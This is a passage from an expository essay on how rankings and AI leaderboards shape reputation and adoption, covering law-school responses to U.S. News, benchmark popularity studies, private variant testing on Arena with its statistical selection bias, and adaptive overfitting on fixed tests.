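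Bowman and Bastedo explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. In the classic demonstration, people spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who got 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who got 65 guessed 45%. A first ranking would anchor opinions in the same way, so a second would add little.

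Alternatively, the ranking may have predicted the change in reputation without causing it. Universities with good citations and staffing may have deserved a better reputation than they had, and academics may have gradually recognized this. The lack of an effect in the second year counts against this explanation, since academics should have kept revising their views, but the first survey may also have been a noisier measure of reputation than the later ones. Because the ranks were not assigned at random, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the music market.

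Bastedo and Bowman (2009), in *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, deal with the catching-up problem more directly. They followed the magazine's top 25 national universities and top 25 liberal arts colleges from 1989 to 2006, controlling for each institution's earlier reputation and for changes in its graduation rate, resources and selectivity. A better rank in 1989 still predicted a better reputation among college leaders 17 years later, with a standardized effect of 0.31. As with the world ranking, the influence came early, and ranks in 2000 did not predict reputation in 2006.

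Oberlin College may show how a ranking can change a college's reputation. It ranked fifth among liberal arts colleges in 1983 and again in 1987, when the ranking was based only on a reputation survey. In 1988 the magazine added other measures, and Oberlin dropped out of the top ten. Over the following years its reputation fell towards its new rank, although the college had changed little.

Stake and Alexeev found the same pattern in the magazine's law school rankings and called it an "echo effect". Morse, the magazine's representative, told Inside Higher Ed that the surveys must be measuring something valuable, because colleges with the best reputations also tend to have the best graduation, retention and admissions figures. That is probably true, but a survey can reflect both real quality and last year's ranking.

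App stores have a shorter feedback loop, because their charts depend largely on recent installs. Ju, Zhao and Aral (2025), in *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps*, studied a large American developer that stopped advertising everywhere for about three weeks. Their data covered six of its games, on iPhones and Android phones, over 500 days in 2018 and 2019. Installs from people who clicked on an advertisement collapsed, but organic installs, by people who hadn't clicked on one, also fell by about 27%. The games' chart positions became 2.3 to 3.3 times worse. At the larger figure, a game in 20th place would drop to about 65th.

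The proposed explanation is that advertisements bring installs, installs raise a game in the chart, and the higher position brings more installs. The data support the first two steps better than the last. When the researchers looked at day-to-day spending instead of the shutoff, each $100 was associated with about 2 extra organic installs, and this association disappeared once they accounted for chart position. They take that as evidence that advertising increases organic installs through the chart, but the original estimate was already statistically indistinguishable from zero, so its disappearance doesn't prove much. The link between chart position and organic installs was only borderline significant (p = 0.07).

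Some people may also have ignored an advertisement and later looked up the game by name, which would count as organic even if the chart played no part. And the developer had moved spending forward into the weeks before the shutoff, which makes the fall look steeper than it would from a normal level. The 27% is good evidence that paid popularity brings unpaid popularity, but it is less clear how much of that effect comes through the chart.

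### What law schools did about their ranks

Unlike songs, institutions can react to being ranked. Sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying how American law schools did so, and their book *Engines of Anxiety* draws on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators.

*U.S. News* dominates law school rankings and ranks every accredited school. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) summarizes the interviews with deans completed by then. Deans said that schools spent much more on marketing. Schools also gave more weight to applicants' scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. Careers offices shifted from advising students to maximizing employment figures. A former head of the law schools' association described outright gaming, such as encouraging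 weak candidates to apply so that the school could reject them and look selective, or temporarily hiring the school's own unemployed graduates.

Most of these deans thought the ranking was bad, and in 2003, 178 of 186 signed a letter warning applicants about it. They changed their schools anyway, because applicants and rivals were watching. This is a clear case of a ranking having authority among people who deny its validity. Sauder and Espeland, in *The Discipline of Rankings*, add that administrators came to internalize the pressure, and that even resisting the rankings encouraged them to do so.

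A few deans disagreed. One welcomed the ranking, saying that "now it's harder to pull the wool over people's eyes", because a school had to show numbers. Some of the changes may well have been improvements. The interviews also can't show what law schools would have done without a ranking, because there was no unranked group to compare them with. A dean may also find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular decision.

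Sauder and Lancaster analyzed law school admissions data from 1996 to 2003. They found that rank affected where students applied and whom schools admitted, and that for some schools this changed the student body enough to affect later ranks. An earlier analysis they cite found that the median LSAT score of a school's entering class could account for 90% of the differences in rank. A school that rises by luck therefore attracts applicants with better scores, which help it keep its higher rank.

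Stake's *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, however, found no evidence that employers responded to changes in the rankings in the salaries they paid graduates or the share of graduates they hired.

### What carries over to AI

Arena's blind voting blocks the simplest kind of herding because it puts voters in the same position as the music listeners who saw no download figures. This protection fails if voters can recognize a model by its style, but even then they have no running total of votes to follow.

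The app store's loop doesn't apply directly to Arena either. More installs move a game up the chart, but more battles on Arena only make a model's score more precise, unless the model also wins a larger share of them. Arena also doesn't ask experts which developers they admire. A chart of the most-used AI models, or a ranking that included a reputation survey, would be much more exposed to these effects.

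Buyers, reporters and investors still see the models in ranked order before they decide what to try, write about or fund, much like the listeners who saw the sorted menu. The visible counts changed which songs succeeded even though listeners could play a song first, so being able to test a model first may not remove the ranking's influence. Nobody is likely to try every model on Arena's main table, so a high place could help a model by getting it onto the shortlist.

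The strength of this effect probably depends on the buyer. A student choosing a college has little experience to go on and can't easily try several. A company that tests candidate models on its own work may be more like the law firms, which could judge graduates by their performance on the job. Switching AI models is also usually easier than switching colleges, so a misleading rank might persuade a customer to try a model but not to keep using it.

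These findings come from other markets, so applying them to AI leaderboards is an inference. A comparable experiment on an AI leaderboard would show all buyers the same models and scores, sorted by rank for a randomly chosen group and alphabetically for the rest, and record which models they tried and which they kept. A stricter version could use identical copies of one model, like those that Singh and colleagues submitted to Arena.

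Blind voting makes no difference to developers, and the law schools are the closest comparison for them. An AI company doesn't have to believe in a leaderboard to try to climb it, as long as it thinks customers and investors are looking. It has more freedom than a law school because it can choose which models to submit and point to other leaderboards, whereas the deans faced one dominant ranking that included their schools with or without their consent.

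The law school findings also suggest that it is hard to judge any leaderboard by its later record. If a high rank brings a developer money and talented staff, its next models may be better, just as a lucky law school got students with higher scores. The ranking would then match the quality of the models, even if the first high rank had been an accident.

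## Studies of which benchmarks are adopted and whether quality explains it

Unlike law schools, which can't choose who ranks them, AI researchers can choose among thousands of benchmarks. If they mostly choose the ones that measure best, a popular benchmark's authority is justified. Several studies have counted which benchmarks researchers use, and a few have compared the popular ones with the rest. These studies cover fixed tests rather than crowd-voted arenas, and academic papers more than commercial releases. Adopting a benchmark is still fairly similar to participating in a leaderboard, because each paper that reports a result on a benchmark adds to its standing, much as a developer's submission adds to a leaderboard's.

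### How unevenly researchers use benchmarks

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) counted how often machine-learning papers used each dataset (a collection of examples for training or testing models). The data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results that anyone could contribute to. The first analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets, grouped into 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis. The catalogue linked papers to datasets partly by searching for names, so some of the counted uses may be little more than mentions.

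They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. With a correction for small samples, it is

G = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

Suppose a task has four datasets, which papers use 13, 3, 3 and 1 times. The counts in the six possible pairs differ by 10, 10, 12, 0, 2 and 2, an average of 6. The average count is 5, so G is 6/(2 × 5), or 0.6.

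That was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language processing, where even its direction depended on the statistical model. This limits what the study implies for today's leaderboards, most of which rank language models.

Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though they had datasets made for their own. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, but the median share of use that went to borrowed datasets was 57.8%. Only about 7% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that task. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

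Koch and colleagues suggest a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them gain ever more standing. They did not test this, and they give good reasons for some concentration. A research community needs many results on a benchmark to learn whether it is useful. Also, only a few institutions have access to some kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

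*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) shows the neglected benchmarks more clearly. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from the same catalogue. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the rest.

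Age probably explains part of this, since older datasets have had longer to collect papers. Among datasets with first results in 2018, Ott and colleagues found that the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision accounted for as much use as the rest combined. Use was still very uneven among datasets of the same age, but clearly less so than in the whole collection.

The catalogue was also incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimated that it held only about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned may have had users it missed. Citation counts, by contrast, apparently overstate use. In a random sample of 365 papers that cited one of 20 datasets, only a small fraction reported any result on the associated benchmark.

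### What popular benchmarks have in common

Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results in 2018. The popular datasets had a median of 14 papers, and the unpopular ones had 2. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones came with a dedicated leaderboard. Ten of the popular datasets and four of the unpopular ones had a first or last author at a top company or university. Popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task and to contain more separate tests. Being part of a competition made no clear difference.

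The result for leaderboards is the most relevant to the participation loop and also one of the firmest. Ott and colleagues tested seven attributes, so a cautious threshold for each is a p-value of about 0.007 (0.05 divided by seven). The leaderboard result meets it, at 0.002, while the result for top institutions, at 0.024, does not. But the comparison does not show that leaderboards attract users. Ott and colleagues point out that a team that builds a leaderboard probably also worked harder to make its benchmark easy to use. Also, 13 of the 20 popular datasets had no leaderboard.

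Of the factors on their list, breadth comes closest to quality. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to measure quality more directly, at least in the software. They collected all 31 benchmarks they could find, from papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, on three safety problems of language models: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and hallucination (plausible falsehoods). Their control group was 382 papers on the same problems that did not introduce a benchmark.

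Two doctoral researchers spent up to four hours trying to run each benchmark's code. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes, and 16% had flawless installation instructions. Automatic tools scored the code for errors, complexity and style. Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citations and stars on GitHub, where most researchers publish code and users can star projects they like. Benchmarks tended to have more stars than the control papers but not significantly more citations.

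The control group can show whether benchmarks attract more attention than other papers. To find out which benchmarks attract the most, Chu and colleagues compared the 31 with each other, mainly by citations per day since publication, which removes most of the advantage older papers have. They excluded self-citations.

| Feature of the benchmark | Relationship with citations per day |
|---|---|
| Highest h-index among its authors | Strong positive correlation (ρ = 0.71) |
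| Code that runs, against no accessible code | More citations (p = 0.004) |
| Code that runs unchanged, against no accessible code | More citations (p = 0.005) |
| Code that needs changes, against no accessible code | No significant difference |
| Coding standards and maintenance | No significant correlation |
| Publication status (leading conference, other conference, unpublished) | No significant difference (p = 0.072) |
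| Authors' region | No significant difference (p = 0.152) |
| Involvement of industry | No significant difference (p = 0.834) |

The h-index measures an author's prominence. A researcher with an h-index of 30 has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. The correlation, ρ, compares two rankings and would be 1 if ranking the benchmarks by author prominence and by citations gave the same order. GitHub stars showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.58 with the citation count of a benchmark's most cited author and no significant relationship with coding standards.

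A benchmark's own success can't explain much of the correlation with the h-index, because one paper can raise its author's h-index by at most one. Prominent researchers may attract users by reputation, or they may make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these two explanations.

The study also does not show that researchers ignore quality. It did not score the benchmarks' questions, which can be excellent even when the code is untidy. Benchmarks with working code tended to have more citations, which suggests that convenience matters, though only about seven benchmarks had no code to run. With so few benchmarks, finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that none exists, especially for publication status.

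Institutional prestige is the least settled factor. In an exploratory regression, Chu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a benchmark's citations and its institutions' places in two university rankings, in contrast to the comparison by Ott and colleagues. But the regression fitted eight variables to 31 benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues call it unstable. They also surveyed 42 researchers in the field, most of whom thought that an author's prominence and institution affect how much attention a paper gets. Four added that a blog post from a large laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic can make a big difference.

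### Whether popular benchmarks measure what they claim to

Code quality and breadth are both quite different from construct validity, which is how well a benchmark measures a concept such as fairness. A test of fairness needs a defensible definition of the term and questions that reflect it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks, and weak construct validity is among the main complaints.

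Benchmarks often leave key terms undefined. Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks for bias in language models and found all four very unclear about what they measured. Terms such as "stereotype" had no fixed meaning, so some test items made little sense.

A benchmark can also be a poor stand-in for the activity it is meant to represent. Models do well on professional exams, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

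A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. One system that seemed good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition and which were visible in most of the positive images. Its performance fell by more than 20% when the images with drains were removed.

Reuel and colleagues studied 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. At most ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. For the others, readers had little way to tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

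These cases show that a benchmark can become popular despite serious faults. They don't show how common such faults are, or that popular benchmarks are worse than obscure ones, because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected critical work. Popular benchmarks also attract more scrutiny, so their faults are more likely to be published.

A good benchmark can also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Benchmarks compiled by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test data private made no difference, which is surprising because it is a standard way to stop models from learning the answers in advance.

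*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* took its 60 benchmarks from the technical reports of major developers, so all of them had already gained some acceptance. The study therefore can't show whether neglected benchmarks would have lasted longer. It does show a trade-off in which benchmarks that have been in use longer offer more past results for comparison but are less likely to distinguish the newest models from one another.

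### How a benchmark becomes the standard

If quality doesn't fully explain which benchmarks are adopted, how they were introduced may be part of the reason. Eriksson and colleagues describe a common route in which a team introduces a benchmark together with a new model, perhaps choosing the questions for convenience. The model becomes popular, other researchers cite it and compare their own models with it, and the benchmark spreads as a side effect, though its makers may never have meant it to be a standard. Once it becomes a standard, researchers have to report results on it even when a more specialized test would suit their work better, and new benchmarks struggle to get noticed.

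This is path dependence, in which an early and partly accidental choice limits later ones. An old example is "Lena", long a standard test picture in image processing. It came from the centrefold of the November 1972 *Playboy*. According to the most credible account, researchers needed a picture and somebody happened to walk in with the magazine.

The choice of benchmarks may also affect which AI methods researchers develop. Koch and Peterson argue that the usual benchmarks, which reward accuracy above all, suited deep learning because its accuracy rises reliably with more data and computing power. Other methods, such as support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014. Benchmarks may have sped up their decline, though a simpler explanation is that deep learning worked better.

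Histories like these are suggestive, but they start from benchmarks that became widely used. Many teams must have released a benchmark with a successful model and seen nobody else use it, and those cases leave little record. A fairer test would compare benchmarks of similar quality, some first released with successful models and others with unsuccessful ones. The music experiments, in which visible download counts changed what later listeners chose, make it plausible that a model's success helps its benchmark spread, but nobody has shown how large this effect is.

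It can also be sensible to use a flawed benchmark because everyone else does, since a score means little without others to compare it with. Suppose one test has results for 50 models and a better test has results for two. A researcher with a new model, and the readers of the paper, will learn much more from the first test about how it compares with others. They may prefer the popular test for this reason, even if they agree that the other is better and there is no pressure to please reviewers.

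So participation makes a benchmark more useful, as the rival explanation holds, but it doesn't improve the questions. A test that rewards spotting chest drains would still do so if a thousand models were ranked on it. Wide participation can also keep a weak benchmark in use long after a better one appears, since nobody gains much by being the first to switch.

A shared benchmark helps people compare models only if everyone runs the same test. When the two testers working for Chu and colleagues found code that no longer worked with OpenAI's software, one rewrote the outdated commands and the other patched around them, and both versions ran. Two papers could easily do the same and report results from slightly different tests under the same benchmark name.

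### A field that never settled on a standard

Research on geospatial foundation models shows that a dominant benchmark is not inevitable. These are general-purpose models, trained mostly on satellite images, that users can adapt to jobs such as mapping crops or floods. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (May 2026), Corley, Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025, which used 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations. Of the 143 papers for which they could calculate overlap with the ten most popular benchmarks, 50 used none of the ten.

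The Gini coefficient for this field was 0.51, but a field can reach that figure without having a leader. If researchers used 80 of 100 benchmarks once each and the other 20 nine times each, the coefficient would be about 0.5, though no benchmark would have even 4% of the use. The figure is also not comparable with the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found, which was for datasets within a single task. The small overlap between papers is the evidence that researchers have not converged.

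They were not getting closer either. The coefficient stayed about level after 2023, and the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Part of that rise may be due to growth in the number of papers, but it is hard to reconcile with a field converging on a common test.

One obvious reason geospatial researchers don't all use the same benchmarks is that their data varies. Satellites carry different sensors and record at different resolutions, and a benchmark designed for radar images can't test a model that handles only ordinary colour images. Corley and colleagues accept this but also blame a lack of coordination. Language-model researchers have a common software tool that runs the same tests in the same way for everyone, and a well-known public leaderboard used it. The geospatial field has collections of datasets but no equivalent tool. This fits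 the idea that a prominent leaderboard draws researchers to the same benchmarks, though one field can't show whether the missing leaderboard or the variety of the data matters more.

The lack of a standard has left researchers unable to say which model is best. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for what seemed to be the same model, benchmark and method. In most cases the results agreed closely, but they differed by at least 5 points in 47 cases and by at least 10 in 18. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 out of 100 in one paper and 62.2 in another at outlining cashew plantations. The papers gave too little detail to establish whether their test setups were the same.

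Corley and colleagues want the field to agree on a small core of benchmarks and a shared tool for running them. They recognize that developers might then train for the core, so they suggest updating it and adding tests on regions and dates that models have not seen. Adopting such a core would also give researchers a rare chance to study how standards form. If independent experts rated the candidate benchmarks before anyone knew which would become popular, researchers could later check whether the best-rated ones were adopted.

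## Private testing before release and the scores left unpublished

A researcher who runs a benchmark in-house can try several versions of a model and report only the best result without readers knowing. Developers can do something similar on Arena through private testing, in which they collect votes on an unreleased model under a code name before deciding what to publish. If a developer then releases the variant with the best score and the other scores stay unpublished, that is selective disclosure. Readers can count the public clones that Hays and colleagues modelled because those remain in the table, but private variants disappear when the test ends.

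Private testing before release is routine. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. LMArena argues that these tests give ordinary users an early look at new models and a chance to influence them.

### Finding the hidden models

Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues collected their own. From January to March 2025, their script entered about 150 battles a day and asked both models who they were. It then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, voted for a tie, and recorded the names Arena revealed. Arena discards battles like these, so the 5,864 they collected should have had almost no effect on the ranking.

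Singh and colleagues attributed a code-named model to a company if its answers repeatedly named that company as its maker. They counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and 4 from Cohere. OpenAI and Nvidia had two each, and Alibaba, Reka, StepFun and xAI had one each. Another 14 models gave no answers that identified their makers. In a smaller crawl of Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, the researchers found 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. None of the models they identified came from an academic laboratory.

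A model's account of its own identity is weak evidence. Arena was testing its own software, which passed each question to a suitable model and usually identified itself as ChatGPT. The researchers knew about this project and corrected for it, but they might have missed similar cases. The amount of evidence also varies by model. Meta's "kronus" identified itself 73 times, while "unicorn-engine-4" and "unicorn-engine-7" did so once each. Still, a few wrong attributions would not close the gap between 27 and 10.

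The purpose of the 27 models is less clear. The crawl coincided with Meta's preparations to launch Llama 4, so it recorded Meta's testing at its busiest and probably undercounted developers with no launch coming up. Some of the models may have been different sizes or successive drafts rather than 27 candidates for one place on the leaderboard. The conference abstract by Singh and colleagues describes an unnamed developer testing 27 variants before publishing one that ranked second. The researchers showed that Meta could have picked a winner by its Arena score, but they never saw the private scores, so they couldn't check whether it did.

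Earlier changes at the top of the leaderboard also suggested parallel testing. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to manage this without testing several variants at once. That seems likely, though a company with two nearly finished models might also do it by releasing them a week apart.

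Singh and colleagues had a stake in the outcome. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and some of the reforms they proposed would help developers like Cohere. The four private models they attributed to Cohere were their own, submitted to measure how much private testing helped. But they could do some of this work only because they were participants. They say in their conference slides that they learned about private testing through their own submissions.

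Variants that developers enter but never sell are some evidence for the first link in the participation loop, that visibility leads to submissions. They aren't conclusive, because developers usually finish training with several candidates and have to choose between them, and Arena may simply be an inexpensive way to get feedback on them. Variants made specifically for Arena would be stronger evidence.

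### Whether everyone had the same chance

Singh and colleagues said the testing practice was undisclosed and favoured a handful of developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both points. It says that the policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many private variants as it liked if Arena had the capacity. It also says that large laboratories submitted more variants because they developed more models.

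Both sides may be partly right about disclosure. In the same reply, Arena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not say so explicitly. A developer could have read that Arena tested unreleased models without realizing that one developer could enter ten and keep the best.

LMArena points out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This shows that a smaller company could get private tests when it asked, but other small companies may not have known to ask. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere itself had never asked before their experiments. Differences in the number of tests could mean that LMArena allowed some companies more tests or that some companies requested more. A record of requests, including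 any that LMArena turned down, would be better evidence of which than either side's totals.

Singh and colleagues also say that developers can retract scores, while LMArena says that it has always published results only for publicly available models. Under that rule, a developer can't release a model and hide its score, but it can decide what to release after seeing the scores. If it releases only one variant, the leaderboard looks the same as if it had entered every variant and deleted the rest.

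### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests N copies of one model. As with public clones, each copy's measured score is the model's true score plus some noise. The noise averages zero, so a copy picked at random gives the true score on average. The highest score is never lower than that of the randomly picked copy, and it is sometimes higher, so its average must be above the true score:

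E[highest of N scores] > E[one score] = true score

This holds whenever there are at least two copies and the scores vary at all. No one has to cheat or misreport a vote.

The size of the gain depends on the noise. A battle between equally good models is like a coin toss, and over n battles the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Around a win rate of 50%, one percentage point is worth about 6.95 Arena points. Putting the two together gives

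standard error in points ≈ 347/√n

At 3,000 votes, this is about 6.3 points. The formula fits Arena's real table fairly well. For the November 2026 leader's vote count, it gives the same interval Arena printed, about 10 points either way.

If the noise follows a bell curve, taking the best of two copies raises the score by an average of 0.56 standard errors, and taking the best of 50 raises it by 2.25.

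| Identical copies tested | Multiplier | Average gain, 3,000 votes each | Average gain, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

The right-hand column shows the gain at Arena's minimum vote count, though Arena says it typically collects more votes. Most of the gain comes from the first few copies. At 3,000 votes, going from one copy to ten adds about 10 points, and going from ten to 50 adds only about 4 more. So a cap on private variants would have to be quite low to reduce the gain much.

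LMArena estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues get about 18 for the same case, but their approximation, √(2 ln N), is too high for any realistic number of copies. Both estimates are within a few points of 14. Near the top of the November table, a 14-point gain would have moved a model up roughly seven places.

This assumes that other developers don't do the same. If every developer tested 50 copies, every score would be about 14 points too high, and the ranking would be no more distorted on average than before. The bias distorts the ranking when some developers test many copies and others test only one, which is why the dispute over access matters so much.

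Fresh votes after release reduce the bias, because the chosen copy has no special luck with new voters. If Arena pools old and new votes, the remaining bias is approximately

initial gain × votes before release / all votes

A gain of 14 points at 3,000 votes falls to 7 at 6,000 votes and to 1.4 at 30,000. LMArena is therefore right that this part of the effect goes to zero. But the score is most inflated on the day of release, when most people probably look at it. If the loop works as proposed, a developer could gain customers and coverage from a rank it loses as more votes come in.

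### When the variants really differ

Developers have little reason to test exact copies. Their variants usually differ in training data, settings or style, so some of them would score higher than others even with unlimited votes. Call the spread of these true scores τ and the noise σ, both measured as standard deviations. If both follow a bell curve, the best of N variants scores higher than the average variant by about

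multiplier × √(τ² + σ²)

A share of that gain, τ² / (τ² + σ²), is real, in the sense that Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant, and more votes will not remove it. With 50 variants, a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes per variant, the total gain is about 47 points, of which about 43 are real and 4 are luck.

Nobody outside the companies knows the true spread among variants, and a simulation can produce almost any gain depending on the spread assumed. Singh and colleagues gave two figures for the gain in their original text, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. These can't come from the same assumptions, since more variants should bring a larger gain. The first implies a total spread of about 65 points and the second about 27. The conference abstract gives neither figure. The larger one may be left over from an earlier draft, since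 LMArena disputed a claimed gain of more than 100 points in its reply.

LMArena objects that the researchers chose the variance arbitrarily and that the plot had nothing to do with the real site. This criticism of the numbers is fair, and neither figure should be treated as a measurement of what Meta or anyone else gained. But it doesn't refute the argument. LMArena's own figure of 11 points also depends on a choice, which is to count luck and leave out real differences between variants, and that choice makes the effect fade to zero.

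LMArena would probably reply that real differences aren't a bias. It argues that any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. For someone who only wants to choose a model from the table, this is a strong argument, because the variant with the lasting 43 points is the one on sale, and voters really do prefer it to the other variants.

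But it may be an improvement only by the standards of Arena's voters. If those voters prefer cheerful answers, testing many variants will find the most cheerful one, and its score will hold up however many more people vote. The obvious example of this risk is the ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customized to please human judges.

Real differences between variants also affect comparisons between developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models in which the weaker family came out ahead because only its developer could test several variants. Suppose B's only entry has a true score of 1210, while A's variants average 1200 with a spread of 20. If A tests ten of them at 3,000 votes each and releases the winner, that model's true score will be about 1229 on average. Readers can correctly conclude from the table that voters prefer A's model, but not that A is better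 at making models, because B might have found a model with a score of 1240 if it had also made ten attempts.

### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues entered two pairs of their own models to see what happens with real voters. The first pair was the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, and the second was two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both 32B versions had done well in Cohere's internal tests, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. On the leaderboard, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them.

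| Pair | Higher score and interval | Lower score and interval | Models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069, about 21 either way | 1052, about 22 either way | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097, about 27 either way | 1059, about 21 either way | 9 |

The intervals overlap in both pairs, but this does not show that the two models in a pair are equally good. Testing whether two scores differ requires the uncertainty of the gap between them, which is smaller than the two margins added together. For the identical copies, the gap of 17 points has a standard error of roughly 15, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. For the two variants, the gap of 38 has a standard error of about 17, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. The variants therefore probably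 did differ in how much voters liked them, even though their intervals overlap slightly.

(These are rough calculations that treat the two scores in each pair as independent.)

LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies' scores was within the expected noise, and that there was no evidence that their true ranks differed. It is right about the noise, since identical models can differ in score only by chance. But Singh and colleagues were trying to show that a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. In this case, the higher score ranked four places above the lower one, so the choice gave the developer an advantage even though the gap was noise.

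Two pairs are too few to show how large the advantage usually is. The researchers stopped at two copies to avoid using more of the voters' time. The intervals also imply only about 1,000 votes per model, so the scores were noisier than they would be at 3,000. The second pair is closer to what a developer would do, but two other variants might have scored 5 or 60 points apart.

### What Arena changed

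Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena keep the scores of all tested variants permanently visible, cap the number of private variants for each launch, and have developers disclose how many they had tested. If readers knew how many variants a developer had tested, they could at least estimate how much to subtract from the published score for luck.

LMArena instead said it would label some scores "provisional." It had previously announced a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Now, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the score would carry the label until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. If a developer chose the highest-scoring of 11 identical copies with 2,000 votes each, selection would inflate its score by about 12 points on average. About 6 of those points would remain when the label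 came off if LMArena pooled votes from before and after release. A developer who tested ten copies would get nearly the same advantage without the label.

The next version of the rules, in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants but did not yet mention a label. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied the label, now worded "preliminary", to any model that had been tested anonymously, however many variants its developer had tried. This closes the gap at ten variants, but the policy no longer specifies how many new votes are needed, only that there must be "enough".

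Arena says its current policy still lets developers test several variants, subject to the system's constraints, and withdraw them. Arena shares the results with them privately. A developer that wants its score published at launch, while the model is available only on Arena, must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model from the table if this turns out to be untrue. This rule addresses developers releasing a different model from the one tested, but not scores that are high because of luck or because the developer chose the best variant.

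The policy includes neither a public count of variants nor a fixed cap on them, and the scores of variants that are never released stay private. Readers can see that a new model's score is preliminary, but not whether the model was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

Arena could remove the luck altogether by calculating a released model's score only from votes cast after release. The developer would have chosen the model using earlier votes, so any luck in those votes would not carry over to the new score. The score would either arrive some days or weeks late or have a very wide confidence interval at launch. This method would not address variants that really suit Arena's voters better, and readers could learn about those only from the number of attempts.

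### Repeated submissions to a fixed test

On Arena, the effect of luck on a model's score fades as new people vote, but a fixed benchmark has no such correction. Suppose 50 models would each correctly answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind, and a test contains 1,000 of those questions. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the top scorer will get about 73%, because it happens to know more of the answers on this test. Running the test again will give the same 73%, so only new questions would expose the error.

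The problem gets worse when developers use earlier scores to decide what to submit next, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the data. This can happen even if the questions are secret. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and learns each set's score. About half the sets will score above 50%, mostly by a percentage point or so. If the developer combines those higher-scoring sets by taking their majority answer to each question, the combined entry will score about 71%. It would score about 50% on new questions, because it is built from random guesses that happened to suit this test.

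In 2015 Blum and Hardt, who described an attack of this kind, proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Random guesses rarely do, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. The number of questions needed to keep the best score accurate then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from a thousand submissions to a million roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

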